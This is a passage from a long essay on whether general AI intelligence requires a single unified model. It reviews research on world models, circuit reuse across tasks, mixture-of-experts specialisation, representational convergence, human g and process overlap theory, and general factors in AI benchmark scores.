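The failure with gravity also depended on how the researchers had set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which the network had to treat as unrelated symbols until training taught it otherwise. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions, their network then fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force. Newton's laws need only two positions, because over a short time step Δt

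next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A transformer can therefore learn Newton's mechanics. But Liu and colleagues knew what they wanted it to find, and they had to remove the information that made Kepler's method possible, which is easier and good enough if the only task is predicting orbits.

### What a general agent must have learned

An agent that pursues many goals can't rely on a shortcut that works for only one of them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem. It applies to an agent in a world with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can always see which state the world is in, and can eventually get from any state to any other. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states never change.

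The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can see how the agent acts on each goal can work out a model of its world. If P is the probability that a certain action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate of P is at most

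√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.075 when n is 101. So the behavior of an agent that is good at long tasks must reflect quite accurate knowledge of its world.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lift button works 70 per cent of the time, and a robot must bet on whether the lift will come more than a certain number of times in 100 presses. If the threshold is 50, a competent robot will bet on more than 50. If the threshold is 90, it will bet on 90 or fewer. Its preference switches at a threshold of around 70, which reveals the probability.

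The theorem doesn't apply to an agent whose goals extend only to the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing any of the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, yet the estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer tasks. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which no hospital system can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't.

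This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a general agent could get by on tricks that contain no information about how the world works. It is a weaker reply to anyone who requires a single understanding behind the tasks, because the method uses only the agent's behaviour. If three networks and a dispatcher together met the conditions, the method would recover a model of the world from their combined behaviour, even if no single network contained all of it. It would also work on a version of Block's machine that listed the best action for every situation and goal. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

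The theorem also does not cover correction, because it assumes that the probabilities never change. If the lift button broke, a system that stored the button's reliability in one place could update one number, but the table would need new entries for every goal that involved the lift.

### Which forms of the objection survive?

The claim that today's models have nothing behind their answers is hard to defend. They are far too small to store every answer, and what they learn in one task often helps with another, as in Othello. Ngo's contrast between imitation and understanding may also be too sharp. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that children learn much of their reasoning by imitating others, and argues that models have learned to reason similarly. It adds that such reasoning remains brittle without understanding, so Ngo's imitation lawyer might do well until it met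 a case unlike any in the court documents.

The reversal, editing and drug experiments still support a narrower objection, that what a network learns in training often stays tied to the form in which it learned it. Most of the evidence about newly taught facts comes from small or older models, so we don't know how serious the problem is in the best current ones. They can partly make up for it by reasoning before they answer, or by working from facts in the prompt. But a network that stored each fact once, in a form it could use for any task, wouldn't need this help as often.

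Ngo's argument that some tasks can't be split has become harder to test because a single language model can now read a report and write an essay about it. That supports his view that unified systems would be competitive, but it doesn't prove that a group of services could never do the same work.

The objection is strongest against the toolkit. Its translation, diagnosis and scheduling networks cannot pass information about the drug interaction to one another, so somebody has to prepare new training data for each. Drexler could reply that automated development would also prepare the data and retrain every network that needs it. But the process would first have to determine that an interaction found in diagnosis also matters for scheduling appointments and translating leaflets, and some part of it would need to understand how the three tasks are connected to do that.

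## Do trained networks use the same internal parts for different tasks?

A network that translates leaflets, suggests diagnoses and schedules appointments might use one store of medical knowledge or three separate stores that happen to agree. It may not be possible to tell which from its answers, but researchers with the weights can examine its internal parts. They have found some parts that many tasks use and others that only one kind of task uses. How much sharing they find depends heavily on the size of the parts they compare.

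### Finding a part and switching it off

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a large block of neurons, which processes each word separately. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features spread across many neurons that stand for something more specific, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or features that together produce some behaviour.

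Suppose a model correctly answers 101 when asked for 86 + 15. Researchers run it again on 86 + 16 and copy the activity of one neuron from the second run into the first. If this makes the model more likely to answer 102, the neuron contributes to the sum. Testing millions of neurons this way would take too long, so a common shortcut estimates the importance of all of them at once:

importance = (activity on 86 + 15 − activity on 86 + 16) × slope

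The slope measures how much the model's preference for 101 over 102 changes when the neuron's activity rises slightly. If the activity is 2.0 for one sum and 0.5 for the other, and the slope is 0.4, the importance is 0.6. Researchers can then switch off the most important neurons and see which tasks the model does worse on.

Researchers can also swap one feature for another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The model had evidently used the state as an intermediate step.

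Without an experiment of this kind, a match between a feature and a task proves little. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a small set of features accounted for 91 to 95 per cent of the difference between a model's representations of closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. Yet none of the features the researchers identified could make the model switch from one language to the other.

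Switching parts off can mislead too. If every task needs a certain part, removing it will harm any task without showing how the model does that particular task. Large models may also have several parts that can do the same job. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that a shared set of attention heads in very large models could be enough to produce a behaviour without being the only set that can.

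### Copying names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and must name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads the colours of a pencil, a necklace and a lighter, and must give the pencil's colour.

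In the name task, some heads notice that Robert appears twice. Others then suppress Robert, and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. In the colour task, heads notice that the pencil appears twice, others point towards it, and many of the same copying heads supply its colour. The circuits had 25 heads in common, with four more used only for names and three only for colours:

overlap = parts in both circuits / parts in either circuit = 25/32 = 78 per cent

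GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share only about two.

The model always preferred the right name but got only 49.6 per cent of the colours right. The suppressing heads were active in the colour task but acted on right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, the model's accuracy on colours rose to 93.7 per cent. This is better evidence of a shared method than the overlap is, because the researchers used what they knew about one task to improve the model's performance on the other.

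However, the tasks mainly shared a way to choose between words in the text and copy one. A hospital's system could use the same heads to copy a drug's name into a leaflet and an appointment letter, even if it had learned nothing about the drug. A reused head can also produce different outputs for each task, as *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes.

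High overlap is also less informative than it looks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, logic and school science, in five small models. They first built circuits from whole heads and blocks. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the circuit of another task. With circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. (A different method of finding circuits gave 5.4 and 26.8.)

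One block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons in it. But the neurons used also vary widely between examples of the same task. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89 per cent for whole heads and blocks. A description in terms of neurons can therefore separate addition from logic but may not describe how the model adds in general.

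### One concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues found a less mechanical kind of sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and oppositeness in each language, while other features represented the language itself. Of 27 features in the seemingly multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten mattered enough to appear in all three simplified circuits.

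They then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model produced synonyms in French and Chinese as well. The swap needed activity about six times the normal level, so it shows that the model can use the same features across languages, but not exactly how much it normally depends on them.

Sharing appears to grow with model size. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) also found highly similar features across languages in models trained for the study on different language mixtures. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) offers some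 contrary evidence, arguing that writing systems shape the representations more than the structure of the languages does. Claude 3.5 Haiku also does not handle all languages equally, since English works as its default output.

These results come from the cases that the method could explain. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model did. A shared feature for "small", a common word in every language, also does not guarantee that the model will recall a drug interaction learned from a few English reports as well in French as in English.

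### Rules of thumb

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. It has apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately.

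The same rule of thumb turned up in very different texts, even though relying on such a rule looks like evidence against shared understanding. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a table of business costs. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the model could find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

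A model can therefore calculate by rules of thumb and still share those rules between tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar sharing in five models with about 2 to 8 billion weights. The circuits depended more on the task than on the form of the input. Those for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were alike, although the two inputs have no symbols in common, while the circuit for merely spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words was different.

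Rules of thumb become a problem when they disagree or don't cover a case. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions from taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed street maps from those directions, the maps contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds, although a driver who knew the map would have found another route.

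### The same picture from different parts

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) worry that such disorder is common even in networks that perform very well. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. In their example, a network might use one set of parts for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so a better method of arithmetic learned in calculus would not help with physics.

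They illustrate this with two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made random changes to the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Because these networks only draw one picture, the researchers can also display the activity of every neuron as a picture and see how each network puts the skull together.

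The Picbreeder network produced the skull from orderly parts. For example, such a network can make a picture symmetric using one neuron that calculates e^(−x²), where x is the distance to the right of the centre line. The neuron's output is the same for x = 2 and x = −2, so later neurons that use it treat both sides alike. The network trained by gradient descent produced the same skull from far more disorganised parts, and changing its weights was much less likely to vary the picture in a sensible way.

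This proves that networks can produce perfect output with very different internals, but it is weak evidence about language models. A network trained to draw one skull never has to reuse its knowledge for another task, so its training does little to encourage good organisation. A language model has to add numbers in thousands of contexts, and the feature for 6 and 9 shows that it sometimes reuses one part for many of them. But Coda-Forno and colleagues seemed to find separate entries for a fact and its reversal, which look like a fracture. Large models probably contain both shared and fractured parts, and nobody yet knows in what proportion.

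### Forty-six tasks in six models

Most of these studies compare a few tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most.

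The important neurons for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks from different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even a grammar task and an arithmetic task share far more important neurons than chance would predict. But when the researchers disrupted the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, they found that the shared neurons mattered much less than the others.

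| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, per cent | Loss of accuracy in other domains, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the divisions in the larger models reflect how those models solve the problems, not just how the problems are worded. But the experiment left out attention heads, so it would have missed shared copying machinery like that in GPT-2 Medium.

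These results count against the idea that a single model applies one general reasoning skill to everything, and they may help explain why training on mathematics transfers so unevenly. But Han and colleagues suggest that the separation is useful because it reduces negative transfer between kinds of reasoning. Shared understanding would also benefit from some separation, since correcting what a model has learned about a drug's side effects should not change its grammar.

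Separate neurons can also use the same knowledge. In a transformer, every head and block reads from a common list of numbers for each word and adds its results to that list. A part that specialises in social reasoning can therefore use what a part for physical reasoning has already computed. The networks in the collection do not share such a list.

### What do the experts in a model specialise in?

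Some models are divided into parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as Mistral's Mixtral, many layers contain several blocks of neurons called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small network called a router picks a few experts and adds up their outputs. The name suggests that each expert specializes in a subject, such as medicine or chess.

Early evidence from Mixtral did not fit that view. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that researchers found little difference in which experts handled text from different sources, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* considers the alternative that each expert covers many small, unrelated topics.

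Specialisation is clearer inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that one expert often serves several domains but uses different neurons for each. Even when the comparison included only the few tokens that occurred in all 18 groups of texts, experts used different neurons for the same token in different domains.

Some experts matter more for one subject than for others. *What Gets Activated* (2026) identifies experts associated with particular domains and varies the weight the router gives them. With more weight on the mathematics experts, a DeepSeek model scored 86.8 per cent in mathematics, and with less weight it scored 81.3. Mixtral scored 82.1 and 78.1, and a Qwen model 81.6 and 80.4. If only those experts handled mathematics, reducing their weight should have lowered the scores more. The boundaries between experts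 are therefore a poor guide to the boundaries between skills, and a mixture-of-experts model is not simply a collection of separate specialist models.

### Do separately trained networks become alike?

The contrast between the single model and the collection would matter less if separately trained networks learned the same representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations are increasingly converging. They reason that photographs and sentences both come from the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should represent it in similar ways.

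Huh and colleagues also argue that networks trained on more tasks should converge, since fewer representations can support a hundred tasks than can support ten. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a large enough network could handle the extra tasks by adding separate parts.

To compare two networks, they check whether both treat the same things as similar. Take a photograph of a beagle and its caption. A vision model finds the k photographs most like the beagle, and a language model finds the k captions most like the beagle's caption. Then

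agreement = number of pairs that both models chose / k

If k is 10 and three of the 10 photographs belong with three of the 10 captions, the agreement is 0.3. The overall score is the average agreement over all the pairs. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more alike.

Critics have since found several problems with the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to score high by chance. Some similarity measures also rise when a network uses more numbers to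 represent each item.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that captions no longer matched their photographs, and measuring how much agreement remained. After the correction, the evidence that networks were converging on the same overall layout largely disappeared, but agreement on which items were close neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove signs of a shared layout, so they regard the question of whether networks converge on one as open.

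Even agreement about neighbours may be superficial. The original test of language and vision used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the nearest match to a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models agree with vision models less than the earlier trend predicted.

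When the number of neighbours grew with the pool, agreement between language and vision models stayed about the same. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories, such as cars and dogs, but arrange the details differently. Those details matter in a hospital, where an X-ray network and a language model might both separate lungs from bones but differ in which shadows on a lung they represent as similar.

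Similar representations would still make a collection of networks easier to unify. Engineers can sometimes join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another by training only a simple connecting layer. Huh and colleagues cite work that joined the early layers of a network trained on English to the later layers of one trained on French. But this works best when both networks have learned about the same things. The collection's chess network wasn't trained on images of lungs, so it has nothing to align with the X-ray network's representation of a lung. Even if two networks had identical representations, those representations would stop matching once engineers retrained only one of the networks.

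## Is human general intelligence itself made of reusable parts?

Both sides take people as their model of general intelligence. Drexler starts from how people learn, and his critics point to the lawyer who reads about a new law once and changes her advice wherever it applies. But if human general intelligence also comes from many parts reused for different tasks, critics can't rule out a set of AI services as general intelligence just because it has parts. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human intelligence is made of such parts.

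### One factor behind every test

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later psychologists found the same pattern in adults and with almost every kind of mental test. For example, people who know many words tend to be better than average at remembering digits and imagining how a shape would look from behind.

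Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such pattern.

Psychologists often summarise these correlations by looking for the weighted average of all the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If k tests all correlate equally, at r, this average captures the following share of the variance:

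share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.47, their first principal component accounts for 52 per cent of the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the usual range as 40 to 60 per cent. This share depends only on the number of tests and their correlation, so a high share only restates that the scores go together and doesn't explain why.

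Spearman's explanation was that every test depends on one general factor, which he called g, and on a skill specific to that test:

score = a × g + specific skill

Here a measures how strongly the test depends on g. In standard units, the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their a values. If a is 0.8 for a reasoning test and 0.6 for a memory test, the correlation should be 0.48.

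As a measurement, g works well, predicting school results, job performance and even health. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which different sets of tests gave values of g that correlated with one another at more than 0.95. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes the existence of g as largely undisputed today, which is fair if g means the statistic. But psychologists still disagree about whether any single thing in the mind corresponds to it. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed mental processing speed or a particular brain network.

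### Overlap without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that similar correlations could arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, every bond in this model has an equal chance of being used in a test.

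Suppose that there are N bonds. The strength of each varies from person to person with a variance of 1, and being strong in one bond says nothing about the others. A person's score is the total strength of the bonds that the test uses. If test A uses a share p of the bonds, its scores have a variance of pN. If test B uses a share q, its scores have a variance of qN. On average the two tests have pqN bonds in common, and only these make the scores rise and fall together, so

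correlation = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 bonds, p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, test A uses 400 bonds, test B uses 600, and they share about 240. The correlation between the tests is 240/√(400 × 600), or 0.49. That is about the average correlation between real people's scores on different tests, although the example includes no general ability.

The correlation √(pq) equals √p × √q, a product of one number for each test, just as in Spearman's model. A researcher who had only the correlations therefore couldn't tell whether they came from one general factor or from a thousand independent bonds. She could even calculate a useful g for Thomson's imaginary people, which would roughly measure the total strength of a person's bonds and predict how well that person did on the next test.

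Thomson's model has its own problems. If every test used a tenth of the bonds, the average correlation would be only 0.1. To reach 0.47, the typical test would have to use nearly half of them, which is hard to believe of a test in which people repeat a list of digits. Purely random selection of bonds also can't explain why vocabulary tests correlate better with reading tests than with puzzles about shapes. Psychologists who accept Spearman's g explain this pattern with narrower factors below g, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which some researchers now use to score AI.

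The general idea of overlap is harder to reject than Thomson's version. The general idea implies that the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that such tests seem impossible to make, so neither side can run the experiment that would settle the matter.

Abilities might also help one another grow, as in a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. A child who reads well, for example, learns more from her mathematics textbook. Such effects could produce the correlations between abilities even if the abilities began with no parts in common and had no common cause.

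### Process overlap theory

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived Thomson's idea without the random selection. According to their process overlap theory, word tests use verbal processes and shape tests use spatial ones, but both also use executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. All tests therefore overlap, and tests of the same kind overlap more.

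*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under the theory, a person can make up for one weak verbal process with another verbal process, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process. Her chance of a right answer is roughly the product of her chances of succeeding at each necessary step. Suppose a word puzzle requires her to keep the instructions in mind, which she manages 90 per cent of the time, and to find the word, which she manages 80 per cent of the time. She will solve 72 per cent of such puzzles. If she could keep the instructions in mind only 40 per cent of the time, she could solve at most 40 per cent, however many words she knew.

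Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, describe g in this theory as an index of abilities, not an ability itself. Similarly, a price index summarises changes in the prices of bread, rent and petrol but doesn't cause them.

A defender of Spearman could reply that if a few executive processes limit performance on nearly every test, they are a general ability under another name. The disagreement then depends on whether these processes are separate. If they are, some people should be good at ignoring distractions but bad at keeping goals in mind, and a single score would describe those people poorly.

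### Brain regions with many jobs

Evidence from the brain also suggests that people reuse the same parts for different tasks. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that brain circuits often take on new uses without losing their old ones, a process he called neural reuse. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments on eleven kinds of task, including vision, language and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them. Reading almost certainly depends on reuse, because writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a brain region for it.

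But a region in these studies contains millions of neurons, and two tasks could use different neurons within it, as Li and Subramani found with the large blocks in language models.

The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied a set of regions that are active in an especially wide range of tasks, which he calls the multiple-demand network. They lie mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, towards the front and the upper back of the brain. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* lists tasks that activate the network, including working memory, holding back a response and switching attention.

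Duncan links the network to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, as opposed to crystallised intelligence, which depends on what a person already knows. *Binet's Error* describes how he used this distinction to explain why frontal lobe damage often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, although doctors had long regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence. He argued that IQ tests measure both kinds of intelligence, so a patient who has trouble with new problems can still score well on questions about vocabulary and facts.

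In one of his experiments, people watched pairs of letters and digits flash past. They had to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when they saw a certain cue. The researchers checked that everyone understood and remembered the rules, but people still often failed to follow them. In related experiments, adding rules could cause more mistakes even when people knew that the extra rules didn't apply at that moment. We would expect these failures if many tasks depend on the same limited ability to organise what to do next.

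Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which are necessary for it. Brain injuries are better evidence of that. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reports on 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people, who all took a difficult test of visual patterns. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worst. This is evidence against the claim that fluid intelligence depends on a wider network that includes the parietal lobes.

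Even if the network is necessary for intelligence tests, it may not explain everything that makes people capable. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, including Duncan (2022), recount earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence accounted for patients' difficulties with several classic laboratory tests, but not with a task closer to everyday life.

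The multiple-demand network could be the physical basis of Spearman's g, or it could be the overlap between the processes that Kovacs and Conway describe. Either way, it consists of several regions that work with more specialised ones, such as those for vision and language. So human general intelligence seems to depend on reusable parts, although some have a much wider range of uses than others.

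### A general factor across AI models

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 public language models and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. One reason may be that the tests were more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, and none measured spatial ability. Another is that half the tests had more than 500 questions, so luck had little effect on those scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

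Other researchers have found much the same with different models and tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied models that had only been pretrained. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used thousands of public models but only one collection of reasoning puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both took their scores from a commercial leaderboard. Zhu included tests based on paid work and counted some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

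| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained by one factor, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72 (of the variance that the tests share) |

Epoch AI has gone further and put models and tests on one scale. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the expected score is

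score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α measures how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. If α is 2, it scores 88 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and it predicted most scores on the widely used benchmarks quite well. They acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Anthropic's models, for example, scored higher than predicted on a programming test and lower than predicted on a test that used images.

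### What produces the factor?

A general factor across models doesn't show that any of them has a general ability. Suppose three companies each use the toolkit to train separate networks for translation, X-rays and chess. The company with the smallest budget scores 50, 60 and 40 on the three tasks, the one with the middle budget scores 70, 70 and 60, and the one with the largest scores 90, 80 and 80. The scores on every pair of tasks have a correlation of 1, so one factor explains all of the variance. But the networks share no weights, and the factor measures only how much each company spent.

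Real models differ in much the same way. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained by the same recipe, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of weights.

Kearns concluded that the dominant factor largely reflected model size. After he allowed for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which happens to be close to the human figure. When he built a statistical model that allowed for both size and the way scores level off near 0 and 100 per cent, the dominant factor split into two large factors and a smaller one. But nearly the same split appeared when he allowed only for the levelling off, so size can't be the whole explanation.

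Release dates matter too, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time. In Zhu's data, a similar correction reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. But with only 96 cases, the true effect could range from a small rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points.

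Some of what remains may reflect learning that carries over between subjects, but it may also come from companies working on every subject at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability controls performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a company that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. It contrasts this with a "contingent" world, in which each ability needs separate work and companies do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

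Epoch AI found slight evidence for the second. The first component explained only about half of the variance, perhaps because the tests were more varied and included video and computer use. The next component separated models good at working as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end, as we would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and other skills had not fully followed. But this component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the models are now old.

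Factor analysis can also miss an ability that every task requires. The ADeLe Team, which developed scales for measuring AI abilities, points out that an ability can appear as a factor only if models differ in it. If every model in a study could read English equally well, reading would not show up as a factor, even if all the tests depended on it. Likewise, Spearman's g describes differences between people, so it can't show how many mechanisms one person uses. To find out what a system's tasks have in common, researchers have to switch off parts of the system or change what it has learned, then see how its performance on other tasks changes.

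### What a person's parts share

Humans are a good counterexample for Drexler to use against the claim that a general intelligence can't consist of specialised parts, because they have specialised parts and are still generally intelligent. The example helps him less against critics who ask how those parts work together.

A doctor who reads about a dangerous drug interaction can use that memory when she diagnoses a patient, books an appointment or explains a leaflet. She has only one body, so her abilities must combine to produce one course of action, and its results affect them all. If she misreads a label and gives the wrong dose, she sees the patient get worse, hears the nurse's alarm and remembers both the next time she picks up a similar bottle. In the collection, the translation network learns nothing from the X-ray network's mistakes.

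Split-brain patients show how much this unity depends on connections. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When such a patient saw a picture of a spoon only on the left, the right half received it. The patient usually couldn't name the spoon, because speech depended on the left half, but could pick one out by touch with the left hand. Each half still worked, and these patients seemed largely normal in daily life, but information in one half was no longer available to the other.

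High test scores don't guarantee that a person can use earlier experience to solve later problems. Henry Molaison, who had severe memory loss, scored above average but could not use most of what happened in the morning to solve a problem in the afternoon. A measure of g would have detected almost none of this impairment.

Healthy people also often fail to use what they know. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980, students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only a minority thought of this unprompted, but most did once the researchers suggested using the story. Since people don't always pass the reuse test, it would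 be unfair to require an AI system to pass it every time. But the students needed only a hint to connect the two problems, whereas the toolkit's separate networks would need new training.

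## Does general intelligence have to sit in a single model?

Human intelligence depends on how well a person's parts are connected. The same may be true of an AI system, and some of its parts can lie outside the trained network. A language model that works as an agent needs a harness, which is software that gives it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. Engineers can change the harness without changing the network's weights, and this can determine whether the system solves an unfamiliar problem. The best measurements of this effect come from a set of small computer games.

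### Learning a game without the rules

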